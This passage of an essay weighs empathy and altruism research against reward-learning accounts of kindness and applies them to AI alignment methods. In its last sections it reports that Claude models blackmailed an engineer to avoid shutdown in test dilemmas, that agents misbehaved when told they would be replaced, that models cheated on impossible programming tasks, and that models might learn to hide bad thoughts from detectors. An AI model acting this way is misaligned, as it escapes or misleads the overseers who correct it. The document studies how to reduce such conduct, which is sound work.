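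Psychological egoism is the view that people always act ultimately for their own benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* treats egoism and altruism as claims about what motivates people, not about what should. The dispute is about ultimate desires, which are those a person doesn't have merely as a means to something else. Egoism is false if people ever have an ultimate desire for another's good, even if they also hope for thanks. This is a weaker condition than altruism in one everyday sense, noted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, which requires acting solely out of concern for someone else.

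Lincoln's answer doesn't show which kind of desire he had. Relief can follow a rescue without being its aim, as Piccinini and Schulz point out in *The Ways of Altruism* (2018). He may have cared about the piglets and felt better once they were safe, or he may have rescued them because he found the squealing unbearable.

Piccinini and Schulz also separate what a desire is for from what produced it. They call an ultimate desire to help others "nonclassical altruism" when it comes from a mechanism that evolved to benefit the learner, chiefly learning from reward. Pope thinks something like this happens in childhood. But reward can only reinforce a desire to help that has already occurred, so the first such desires need another source. One candidate is an inborn disposition to want to soothe a crying baby. Genes would then produce the desire itself, which is different from rewarding an act or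 a thought.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

To find out what helpers want, an experimenter has to separate relieving the other person's distress from relieving the helper's own. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues at the University of Kansas did this by varying how easily people could leave. They asked 44 women students to watch what seemed to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. It was actually a videotape, and Elaine was acting. After two rounds she looked very upset and explained that a horse had once thrown her onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked the student watching whether she would take Elaine's place.

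Half of the students had to watch only two rounds, so they could refuse and leave. The others would have to go on watching if they refused. Batson's team also tried to vary how much empathy the students felt by telling half of them that Elaine's interests and values were very similar to their own.

A student who wants to stop feeling bad can leave, which is easier than taking Elaine's shocks, so she should help mainly when she can't leave. A student who wants Elaine's pain to stop can't achieve that by leaving, so she should help whether or not she can leave.

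| | Could easily leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different from her | 18% helped | 64% helped |
| Elaine seemed similar to her | 91% helped | 82% helped |

The students in the first row behaved as if they wanted to end their own discomfort, and those in the second as if they wanted to end Elaine's. Each figure comes from only 11 students. The difference between 2 out of 11 and 10 out of 11 is still hard to attribute to chance, but the experiment was too small to show that ease of escape had no effect on the students who felt similar to Elaine.

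A second experiment used a placebo to change how students interpreted their feelings. The researchers told some students that the pill caused unease. These students blamed the pill for their distress and interpreted their other feelings as concern for Elaine, and 83 per cent of them helped even when they could easily leave. Students who were told that the pill caused warm feelings attributed their warmth to it and so noticed mainly their distress. Only 33 per cent of them helped when they could easily leave.

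Critics replied that leaving the room doesn't stop people from thinking about Elaine. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this objection by telling some participants that a training exercise would soon delete their memory of a young woman's troubles. Participants who felt empathy for her were still willing to help.

People might also help to avoid blame from others or from themselves. To test this, Batson's team let some people refuse in secret and gave others an excuse by telling them that most people had refused. Those who felt a lot of empathy still helped. Batson and Shaw reviewed these tests in *Evidence for Altruism* (1991) and concluded that they gave impressive support to the idea that empathy produces a desire for the other person's good.

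In another of the experiments, some participants learned that a person they had expected to help no longer needed help. Those who felt empathy cheered up about as much as if they had helped the person themselves. The Association for Psychological Science describes a similar result in small children, whose pupils shrank both when they helped and when they saw somebody else help. This is hard to explain if the children only want credit for helping. In Byrnes's terms, it looks more like Sympathy Reward than Approval Reward.

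### Sadness, and feeling at one with someone

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, proposed a different selfish motive. Watching Elaine with empathy makes people sad as well as concerned, and most people have learned that good deeds cheer them up. Leaving the room doesn't relieve the sadness, so Cialdini's explanation also predicts that empathic people will help even when they could leave.

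In 1987 Cialdini and colleagues gave people a placebo and told some of them that it would temporarily keep their mood from changing. People who felt empathy helped less if they had been told this, as we would expect if they were helping to cheer themselves up. Batson thought that hearing about a strange drug might have distracted them from the person in need. In 1989 his team instead told people that they were about to see a film that would improve their mood whether or not they helped. Those who felt a lot of empathy still helped, although they no longer needed to do so to feel better.

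By 1997 Cialdini's group had another explanation, that empathy blurs the boundary between oneself and the other person. If I see part of myself in you, helping you is partly helping myself. When the researchers controlled for this feeling of oneness, empathy no longer predicted helping. Batson replied with experiments in which participants heard about a struggling student, Katie Banks, who was said to attend either their own university or a rival one. Empathy increased helping in both cases, even though people should feel less at one with a student from a rival university.

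Oneness resembles the overlap between "me" and "her" that Millidge thinks produces empathy. But an overlap in how the brain represents two people doesn't make a motive selfish. A father whose brain uses the same cells for his own pain and his daughter's can still know whose pain it is and want hers to stop.

In their 2010 chapter *Altruism*, Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder think that Batson's work has made several popular selfish explanations of helping unlikely, but hasn't excluded them all. Nobody could, because someone defending egoism can always suggest another private benefit. But each new suggestion has to explain why people who feel empathy keep helping when escape is easy, refusal is secret and their mood will improve anyway. The simplest explanation is that some of these people want the other person to be all right.

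That supports the third step of Pope's argument. But it doesn't favour Pope over Byrnes, because Batson's experiments concern what adults want, not which rewards made them want it.

### The motives behind giving money

People appear less kind in studies with real money. FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2015), in *Empathic concern drives costly altruism*, gave each participant £20 and let them spend up to £1 of it in each of 20 trials to reduce an electric shock to another person. Spending nothing meant the strongest shock, and spending the full pound meant none. Participants met the other person beforehand and then watched video of them reacting to each shock. The video was prerecorded, but the 17 people in the analysis believed it was live.

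Participants kept an average of £12.71. Only one chose "no shock" more than once, doing so on six of the 20 trials. Participants could have left at any point and still been paid for taking part.

People who scored higher on a questionnaire about concern for others gave up more money, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation for a tendency to get upset by other people's distress was only 0.16. But with 17 people, the usual margin of error runs from about 0.07 to 0.81 for the first figure and from −0.35 to 0.59 for the second, so the experiment can't show that one trait matters more than the other. The more upset people felt after one shock, the milder the shock they chose next. Concern and discomfort probably both played a part.

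Grit Hein and colleagues looked for differences in brain activity between motives for generosity. As The Conversation reported, they split 34 women into two groups. Women in one group watched a partner receive painful shocks, and those in the other had a partner who paid to spare them some shocks. Each woman then divided money between herself and another person, who was sometimes this partner. The two groups were equally generous to their partners. But a computer program correctly identified a woman's group 77 per cent of the time from how activity in three brain regions was linked, compared with about half the time for guessing.

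So the same gift can come from different processes, and a brain scan can reveal a difference that the gift doesn't. The scan still didn't show whether the women in the empathy group gave for their partner's sake or to ease their own discomfort. Seeing a partner in pain made the more selfish women more generous, while the women who were already generous gave a stranger just as much as they gave the partner. Receiving a favour increased giving only among the generous women.

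If compassion is partly learned, practice should increase it. *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior* describes a common form of training in which people wish for someone they love to be free from suffering, then wish the same for themselves, a stranger and a person they find difficult. In 2013 Helen Weng and colleagues randomly assigned 41 adults to two weeks of either this training or training in reinterpreting upsetting events. Afterwards they saw one player treat another unfairly in an online game, and could spend up to $5 of their own money to make the unfair player compensate the other. Those trained in compassion spent $1.14 on average, and the others spent $0.62.

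According to *Compassion As an Intervention to Attune to Universal Suffering*, the extra generosity went with changes in the connection between a region involved in self-control and the nucleus accumbens. Weng, Lapate and colleagues (2018) later analysed a trial with the same two kinds of training. In *Visual Attention to Suffering After Compassion Training*, they found that after compassion training, people who looked longer at scenes of suffering had weaker responses in the amygdala. This may partly answer Byrnes's puzzle about why anyone keeps looking at a suffering friend, because someone less alarmed by the sight has less reason to turn away.

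Nobody rewarded the trainees for compassionate thoughts, so other people's reactions can't have been the only influence on those thoughts. But volunteers who know that a course is meant to make them kinder may act accordingly. Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, allowed for this by giving one group a placebo described as a hormone that increases compassion. A third group only became more familiar with people who were suffering. With 57 participants in three groups, the trial could detect only large effects. Compassion training raised activity in a brain region involved in judging value, compared with familiarity alone, but the evidence for an advantage over the placebo was weaker.

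### A parent who wants the child to be well

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson doubted that experiments like Batson's could settle whether human kindness is for others' sake. In *Unto Others* (1998), they asked which kind of parent natural selection would favour. One parent has an ultimate desire for the child to be well. The other wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, but feels bad when the child is in trouble and expects to feel better after helping.

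The selfish parent's help depends on more things going right. Suppose that the altruist who notices a child in trouble goes on to help 95 per cent of the time. The selfish parent must first feel bad about it and then expect that helping will end the feeling. If each of these happens 95 per cent of the time, the child gets help in

0.95 × 0.95 = 90 per cent of cases

The selfish parent may, for example, be too exhausted to feel anything, or may realise that a drink would also end the bad feeling. Sober and Wilson thought that a parent with both kinds of desire would be the most reliable, since one can work when the other fails. If the two desires fail independently, this parent fails to help only 0.5 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.10). So they expected evolution to have given people some ultimate desires for their children's good alongside selfish ones.

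Stich replied in 2007 that the argument underestimates how reliably a selfish parent would help. It assumes that "helping my child will make me feel better" is an ordinary belief, which experience or argument could overturn. But some of what people take for granted, such as how solid objects behave, may be inborn and almost impossible to give up. If the parent's expectation were of this kind, and the bad feeling were equally dependable, both figures in the calculation would be close to 100 per cent and the altruist would have no advantage. According to the 2010 chapter, none of the evolutionary arguments on either side is convincing.

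Armin Schulz, who wrote *The Ways of Altruism* with Gualtiero Piccinini, has since defended a version of the argument that depends on effort. Selfish helpers have to work out each time whether helping will benefit them, which is often impossible. People usually can't know, for example, whether a stranger will return a favour. Piccinini and Schulz think inborn desires to help would evolve where helping is nearly always worthwhile, as with one's own young. Learned desires to help would evolve where the usefulness of helping varies between generations but stays fairly constant within one lifetime. They say their argument isn't conclusive, and an unshakable inborn expectation of feeling better after helping would save effort too.

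Another reply is that "people act for pleasure" can mean either that pleasure is what people ultimately want or that pleasure determines which ultimate desires they keep. The philosopher Justin Garson argued in 2016 that the second could be true without the first. A mother could want her son to be well for his own sake, and have this desire only because it came with pleasure in the past. Turner makes a very similar claim, that reward shapes how a learner thinks without becoming what the learner thinks about. Garson's argument also makes it more important to ask what happens to the desire when the pleasure stops.

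### Prizes for drawing and for helping

Some rewards make people less willing to do something once the rewards stop. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett chose 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing. Others got the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom, with no prizes for using them. The children who had been promised the certificate now spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with 18 per cent for those who got it as a surprise and 17 per cent for those who got nothing.

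Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello ran a similar experiment on helping in 2008. Toddlers aged 20 months picked up things that an adult had dropped and couldn't reach. Some received a small toy each time, some received praise, and some received nothing. In a second phase without toys or praise, the toddlers who had received toys helped 53 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for those who had received praise and 89 per cent for those who had received nothing.

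The groups of toddlers were small, but in 2016 Julia Ulber and colleagues found the same pattern in three-year-olds, who shared less after getting prizes for sharing. Many more studies have tested how prizes affect drawing and other enjoyable activities. Judy Cameron and David Pierce analysed 96 experiments in 1994 and found little harm overall, except when people expected a prize just for doing the task. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan analysed 128 experiments and found that prizes reduced later voluntary activity by about a third of a standard deviation, with larger effects in children. Praise increased voluntary activity in students but not in children. Another analysis by Cameron's group found that prizes can increase interest in initially dull tasks. The two groups have long disagreed about how common the harm is, but both find it when people expect a prize for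 doing something they already enjoy.

A simple model of reward doesn't predict this. Suppose drawing brings a child a reward of 0.6 and the certificate adds 0.4. If the child credits all of it to drawing, the value of drawing rises towards 1, then falls back to 0.6 when the certificates stop. If the child credits the certificate separately, the value of drawing stays at 0.6 throughout. It doesn't end up below 0.6 in either case, yet the children who expected the certificate later drew about half as much as those who never got one.

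Expecting the certificate seems to have mattered, since the children who got the same certificate as a surprise went on drawing as before. Lepper and colleagues suggested that a child who draws for a prize comes to see drawing as something one does for prizes. Similarly, a toddler who gets a toy for handing back each dropped clothes peg may come to see helping as a way to get toys.

The brain's own reward signal differs from a prize because a child can't look forward to a burst of dopamine as such, or conclude that she is drawing to get one. Still, prizes work through the same brain systems. In 2010 Kou Murayama and colleagues paid half of 28 students for doing well at a stopwatch game. When the payments stopped, those students played less in their spare time, and parts of their brains' reward system responded less to success, than students who had never been paid. So an outside reward can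 change how rewarding the activity itself is.

These experiments therefore don't show that reward in general undermines kindness. A smile from someone you've helped is more like praise than like a toy, and most of the rewards in Pope's account of childhood are of this kind. The danger comes from rewards that the learner can foresee and think about separately from the person in need. Language models that have read about graders may be more like the children who knew about the certificate in advance than the children who were surprised by it.

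### A button that kills everyone

In the 2022 thread, a participant who took Pope's side imagined a button that would kill everyone but maximise the reward of whoever pressed it. The participant thought most people would refuse to press it, even though their reward circuitry would favour doing so. So people's values can differ from what their circuitry rewards, which the participant considered a good thing. But the participant agreed that someone who had pressed the button once would want to press it again.

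Both judgements fit the usual rule for learning. Suppose that the thought of everyone dying gives the plan a value of −10, and pressing the button brings a reward of 100. Before the first press, the person expects −10 and refuses. If somebody forces their hand onto the button, the prediction error is 100 − (−10) = 110. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value is

−10 + 0.1 × 110 = 1

One press would be enough to make the plan attractive. The numbers are invented, but doctors described a similar real case in 1986. A woman with an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain discovered that it also produced pleasure. She came to spend whole days stimulating herself, and neglected her hygiene and her family.

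Byrnes agrees that knowing about such a button isn't the same as wanting it. In *Reward button alignment*, he suggests that a learner would need a few experiences of the reward to become addicted. In *Reward Function Design*, he uses addictive drugs as an example of the value function winning against the reward function, since many people avoid them because they don't want to become addicts. Some alcoholics change their own rewards to suit their values by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

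A reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested another reason for refusing. People may treat a reward as evidence that something is good, much as they treat a sight as evidence that something is there. If they know that a button produces pleasure whatever it does to the world, they wouldn't take the pleasure as evidence that pressing it is good, just as they don't conclude that a stick in water is bent when they know it only looks bent. But the woman with the electrode presumably knew where her pleasure came from, and knowing didn't protect her.

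The example shows that people don't pursue every reward they know about, which counts against the idea that all learners trained by reward simply want more of it. It is weaker evidence that kindness outlasts its rewards, because the person who refuses is relying on values that other rewards have supported all their life, and perhaps still support. If Byrnes is right about the compassion circuit, the mere thought of all those deaths is painful, so refusing brings an immediate reward. Pope's side would need evidence that people go on refusing after that pain has gone.

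### Whether a desire needs continued support

Byrnes doubts that desires would outlast their rewards. *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* contrasts two accounts of how desires change over a lifetime. In one, people learn what to want as children and then keep those desires. In the other, which Byrnes prefers, they go on learning and lose desires that no longer bring reward. He accepts some exceptions, such as accents and childhood phobias.

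His evidence includes depression, in which people who stop enjoying things also stop wanting to do them. He also points out that parents' influence on their children's behaviour tends to fade as the children grow up. In a comment under *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he gives the example of a mouse that has learned that the smell of cheese leads to cheese. If the smell stops leading to cheese, he expects the mouse to unlearn the connection quickly, whatever happened when it was young.

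Unlearning is less complete than this suggests. Ivan Pavlov found that a dog that had stopped salivating at a signal would often start again after a rest, and later researchers found that such a response can also return when an animal moves to a different place. Animals seem to learn something new about the signal while keeping what they first learned. An old kindness or cruelty might likewise return in the right circumstances.

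The standard rule also implies that a desire weakens through disappointment, not through the passing of time. Byrnes wants to visit Paris but has never been there, so nothing has yet corrected his idea of it. A woman who cares about a friend she hasn't seen for years may keep caring for the same reason. But if she often helps the friend and never finds it rewarding, even when she thinks of the friend feeling better, the rule predicts that she will gradually stop wanting to help.

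Pope and Byrnes could therefore both be right about most people. Ordinary life keeps rewarding kindness, through friends' reactions, the helper's own thoughts, or both, so the theories make different predictions only for people who have lost those rewards. Depression comes closest to this, but it dulls nearly everything at once. A better test would be someone who grew up compassionate and then lost only the inborn reactions to other people's distress, perhaps through a brain injury. If that person's concern for others faded over months of ordinary life, that would support Byrnes. If it lasted, that would support the idea that compassion, once learned, can continue without reward.

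### Shaping desires too much or too little

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* treats persistence as a general problem for systems that learn as brains do. Byrnes divides their learning into learning facts, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and "sculpting", which changes desires to match the reward function more closely. He thinks sculpting can go too far or stop too soon.

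Suppose that a reward function gives 1 whenever people smile, and that forcing them to smile counts. A learner begins with a dislike of coercion worth −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of forcing a smile after n experiences of it is

1 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ

After five experiences, this is −0.18, so the learner still dislikes coercion. After seven, it is 0.04, and the learner has begun to like coercion. This is over-sculpting, in which a desire comes to fit a faulty reward too well. Stopping after five experiences would have preserved the dislike. But if the learner had started with a taste for flattery that the reward function was correctly discouraging, stopping early would have preserved that taste. This is under-sculpting, and goal misgeneralisation is one of its results.

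Byrnes thinks that ending all learning of desires at some fixed point, however early, wouldn't solve the problem, because the wrong desire may form before the better one. A system can learn "don't get caught" directly from people's annoyance, but learning "don't mislead" requires a further step. A commenter added that the terms wrongly suggest a safe middle, since a system can have both problems at once.

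Byrnes thinks human compassion avoids some of this because the predictor that recognises people stops learning when nobody is there, so people don't unlearn their concern when they could harm an absent friend and get away with it. This is a form of deliberate under-sculpting, although evolution arranged it rather than the person. A person can also do it on purpose, for example by refusing to try cigarettes for fear of liking them.

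One problem with a desire that no longer changes is that its content may depend on the order in which the learner had its experiences. Another is that it may be too vague to guide the learner in new situations. Suppose a kind man meets an unhappy woman with strict religious beliefs. Talking her out of them might make her happier, but it might also fail to respect her. Byrnes thinks people settle such cases by imagining them from different sides and noticing how they feel, which again draws on their inborn social reactions. A learner with a fixed desire for "human flourishing" but no such reactions would have no feelings of this kind to consult, and might decide almost at random. If so, lasting compassion must include a way to keep learning what is good for people.

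One commenter doubted that this depends on inborn reactions, arguing that language models already reason about unfamiliar moral cases by drawing on what people have written, and that much human morality also comes from culture and argument. The commenter added that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, though many people saw slaves suffer every day. This is an overstatement, since Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop, condemned slave-owning outright in the fourth century, and slaves themselves presumably objected. But many people who were kind to their families did live comfortably with slavery. Byrnes replied that indifference needs no special explanation, since it is the normal attitude to anything a learner has no reason to care about, such as whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves. He finds it surprising that anyone cares about distant strangers at all. He also thinks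 that moral movements succeed by drawing on inborn feelings such as compassion, and that people absorb a culture partly because they want to be like those they admire.

### Whether kindness survives great power

Pope expected his dog lover's affection to survive enormous power. That is a severe test of whether kindness lasts, because power removes many of the ordinary rewards for it. A ruler with absolute power can eat without having friends, and can surround himself with people who praise whatever he does.

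Piccinini and Schulz's distinction suggests that some kinds of kindness are more likely to last than others. If people learn to want to help because others return their favours, that desire should weaken once they no longer need favours, provided they go on learning. An inborn desire to help a suffering child doesn't depend on what the child can do in return, so it has a better chance of lasting. But evolution shaped that desire in small groups where nobody had absolute power, and a ruler may never see the children his decisions harm.

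A commenter under *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* thought that incentives explain more of most people's good conduct than Byrnes allows, because people depend on one another, the police catch many offenders, and no individual can overpower a whole society. The commenter guessed that at least 1 to 5 per cent of people would keep accepting Omega's worsening bargains, and cited colonial Africa as an example of what happens when a powerful group has little to fear from the people it harms.

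Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2008 Gerben van Kleef and colleagues had pairs of strangers tell each other about times when they had suffered. Listeners who generally felt more powerful reported less distress and less compassion. The study didn't assign feelings of power at random, so the link may exist because less compassionate people are more likely to gain power. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues did assign power at random, in a game where leaders could take money for themselves at their followers' expense. Leaders with more followers and more choices took more. Honest people took less at first, but over time their honesty no longer kept them from taking more.

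Byrnes said he agreed with the commenter, because he uses human kindness only to show that such a thing is possible, not that it is common. He had once asked a chatbot for rulers whom absolute power hadn't corrupted, and it suggested several, including Marcus Aurelius, Nelson Mandela and the Indian emperor Ashoka, but he said he knew little about them. Mandela never had absolute power. In an inscription from the third century BC, Ashoka expressed deep remorse for the many people his army had killed and deported in conquering Kalinga. But he kept Kalinga, and in the same inscription he warned the forest peoples that he could still punish them.

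Byrnes may need only a few such people. If even one person stayed kind with nothing to gain from it, developers could try to find out what made that person different and copy it. Pope needs many more, because he infers from how people usually turn out that the problem can't be very hard. But people usually turn out kind when they live among others who can reward and punish them. Very few people have had the kind of power that Pope imagined for his dog lover, and their record is mixed.

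## Attempts to reward an AI system's motives

A person who grades a comforting reply can't see why a model wrote it. But the model's developers can record every number the network computes while writing it, which nobody can do with a child's brain. Unlike genes, developers can also wait until a concept has formed and then base rewards on it. So even if Turner is right about the genome, developers might be able to reward a system for caring about someone.

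### Curiosity rewards

Curiosity rewards, Byrnes's example from AI of a non-behaviourist reward, already depend on a learner's inner state. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a game-playing program that predicted the results of its actions and got a reward when its predictions were wrong. With only one number to predict, the rule would be roughly:

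reward = (what happened − what the program predicted)²

If the program predicts 0.3 and the answer is 0.9, the reward is 0.36. Once it has learned to predict 0.8, the reward for the same event is only 0.01, so the program seeks out events it can't yet predict. With no reward for points or progress, it learned to get through more than 30 per cent of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

This reward was fairly easy to build because the designers had put the prediction in a known place. They can't do the same with concern for other people, because any such concern in a language model would have formed during training, and researchers would have to find it afterwards.

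### Rewards computed from a network's activity

The usual tool for finding a concept in a neural network is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples of the network's internal activity. The simplest kind multiplies each number representing that activity by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, such as the probability that a statement is false.

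In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, used probes to train a model to make up fewer facts. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 wrote long answers to factual questions. A stronger model searched the web and labelled the claims as supported or false, and they trained a probe to predict those labels from Gemma's internal activity. Whenever the probe detected a likely error, the model in training had to keep, retract or correct the claim. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores formed part of the reward, along with ratings for clarity and relevance.

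The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model, but it also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction and inserted the corrections while the model was still writing its answer. Of the 58 points, 35 came from the effect of the inserted corrections on the rest of the answer, 13 from the corrections themselves, and only 10 from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. It still made about as many claims per answer as before, so it hadn't simply become more cautious.

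Using the probes to compute rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for having the stronger model check everything. When the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 256 corrections, the chosen corrections succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than when Gemma rated its own corrections in writing. So the network contained information about its accuracy that was missing from its written ratings.

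This is close to what Turner thought a programmer couldn't do for trees, and it was possible because the model had already learned the relevant concept. A probe for compassion would be harder to train, because labellers can't look up whether a kind reply came from concern or from a wish to please, as they can with a factual claim.

### Whether the probe reads the learner or a judge

During training, the Goodfire probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the learner's text, not the activations of the learner itself. This made the probes harder to fool, but it also meant that the reward depended only on the text, so two learners with opposite motives would have got the same reward for the same sentence. By Byrnes's definition this is a behaviourist reward, even though the score came from inside a network.

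Developers train ordinary reward models to imitate people's judgements. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge points out that a reward model is often a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model, and that it works well although developers put little effort into it. He takes this as evidence that judging what is good is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. He adds that young children know what they want long before they can get it. He therefore expects a system's grasp of human values to carry over to new situations at least as well as its abilities.

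Later work supports the technical part of this. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, built reward models with as few as 400 million parameters that rivalled models over 175 times larger at judging reasoning and safety. A language model can also be used as a reward model without an added layer, but Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, report that such models tend to do worse on unfamiliar material than models with one. Small additions can still learn the wrong thing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes reward models with biases related to an answer's length, expressions of uncertainty and position. Removing a single direction from the network's activity reduced these biases, but other faults were too complex for this to work.

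Millidge warns that a learner may find ways to exploit a reward model if training optimises hard enough against it. Byrnes raised a different objection when a commenter cited Millidge's essay to him. He argued that a reward model evaluates a system's behaviour and not its motives, so it can't be used to check whether the system's account of its own intentions is true.

A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, pointed out that a reward model with a single added layer is basically a probe. That probe is run on the model that does the scoring, but to reward motives, developers would have to run it on the model being trained.

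Even then, the usual training methods would make limited use of it. A language model's activity at each point follows from its parameters and the text so far, so if it writes the same reply twice to the same request, the probe gives the same reading both times. Let r be that reading. When developers adjust the parameters, the average reward can rise in two ways:

slope of average reward = average of (r × slope of the text's log-probability) + average of (slope of r with the text fixed)

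Standard reinforcement learning uses only the part before the plus sign, which makes texts with high readings more likely. That may strengthen concern if concern helps to produce those texts, but a human grader's reward would do the same. The part after the plus sign changes the model's activity while the text stays the same. It might turn politeness into concern, or only produce the pattern the probe detects.

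Nanda thinks both kinds of training deserve research, because a model's internals might reveal whether it acted for the right reasons, which is very hard to specify from behaviour. Many safety researchers would rather not use detectors of bad thoughts in training, since a model might learn to hide such thoughts from them, making the detectors useless for checking the model later.

### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

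Another approach is to put the right reasons into the training text. Anthropic wants its Claude models to be safe, ethical and helpful, and has written a constitution for them that mostly explains these priorities. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons matter. Earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in invented workplace dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI system behaved well. This lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

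A much smaller set of conversations produced the same improvement. In these, the model advised users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, rather than facing a dilemma itself. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without the final preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues had also tried using their reward model to choose good examples from the first set of dilemmas. This worked even less well than choosing examples in which the AI system behaved properly. They think the reward model failed to identify good conduct in this unfamiliar setting, which counts against Millidge's expectation that such judgements carry over easily.

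The reasons can also come from documents instead of conversations. After a model was trained on a large collection of texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, its blackmail rate in one test fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Many of the stories were about setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and none were specifically about blackmail. They described the characters' thoughts as well as their actions. The researchers aren't sure whether this was necessary, or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked.

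Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that documents explaining a model's preferences can determine what it learns from the same examples. They first trained one copy of a small model on documents that attributed its cheese preferences to a belief in affordable products, and another copy on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese, in which the model preferred cream cheese to Brie, for instance. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

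This resembles the two-motive learner, whose starting point determined what it learned from ambiguous rewards, but here the researchers set the starting point deliberately. They then used the method to reduce misconduct by AI agents that learn they may be replaced. In one model, their method cut the misconduct rate from 68 to 5 per cent, while a standard method that trains on good answers and the reasoning behind them cut it to 48 per cent. In another, the rate fell from 54 to 7 per cent with their method and to 14 per cent with the standard one, though the standard method caught up on this second model when given enough examples.

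Adding either explanations or detailed sub-rules to a short list of rules reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. One model did this in 20 per cent of cases with the rules alone, 12 per cent with sub-rules and 2 per cent with explanations.

### How far good conduct carries over

These results are encouraging partly because the tests differed so much from the training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result from adding text about well-behaved AI systems to the material from which a model first learns language. After the same later training, the model given the extra text gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for a model without it. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-on components on texts about a constitution. The components made models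 better at resisting attempts to trick them into misbehaving, although the training included no such attempts.

Rewarding actions can also work, as teaching reasons does. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded an OpenAI model for what it wrote in conversations about realistic problems in medicine, law, engineering and other fields. The reward depended on a list of things a good answer should do, such as admitting an error. These conversations made up only 5 per cent of the reinforcement learning, but the model did better than an otherwise similar one on 44 of 53 independent tests of honesty, safety and related qualities, by 9 percentage points on average.

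In another version, all the special conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, it cheated less on impossible programming tasks. When the researchers used the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. So the improvement came from what they rewarded and not just from the topics.

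This is some of the best evidence for Pope's view, because a reward for outward acts changed something general enough to show up in quite different tasks. The reward may have strengthened a broadly good character that the model had already learned from human writing. But it could also have strengthened a general tendency to write what a careful grader would approve of, which would also score well on many of the tests.

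Training on reasons has a similar weakness, because stated reasons are also text. In the experiments with Claude, "reasoning" meant the explanation the model gave the user, not its private reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues also found that their models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. A model that can state Claude's beliefs and attribute them to Claude hasn't necessarily adopted them.

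The improvements survived further reinforcement learning for harmless conduct. But the researchers don't say that the improvements would survive training that rewards cheating, and they think developers still need to make sure that rewards agree with the constitution. By May 2026 Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, presumably including Claude Mythos 5, which attacked a real software project two months later. This kind of teaching can also make misconduct worse, as the documents in Jose and Stastny's experiment did.

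### Giving an AI system social drives

Byrnes wants to change the reward function itself. His 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a hypothetical in which programmers have an AI system that learns as a brain does but is so far ruthless, and they ask him what reward function to write. Byrnes would start with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, which he thinks make people kind and considerate, and would leave out spite. In his proposed circuit, that means fixing the friend-or-enemy setting so that everyone counts as a friend. This might cause problems, because the circuit recognises other people's feelings by briefly simulating them, and a system that has never felt spite may be bad at recognising it.

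The system would need concepts of human emotions that the reward function could find. Byrnes leans towards letting it watch a lot of video of people. Programmers would then look inside it for the patterns that stand for joy, pain and so on. The system would also need to be interested in people, so that it would use these concepts. For Approval Reward, people would talk to it and praise its work, and programmers could choose whose praise counts.

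Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous. It makes a system want people to feel good, and the surest way to achieve that might be to tie everyone down and give them heroin. The system might even replace humanity with something that feels more pleasure. Unlike a reward for smiles, this reward could track people's feelings perfectly and still encourage an outcome that hardly anyone wants.

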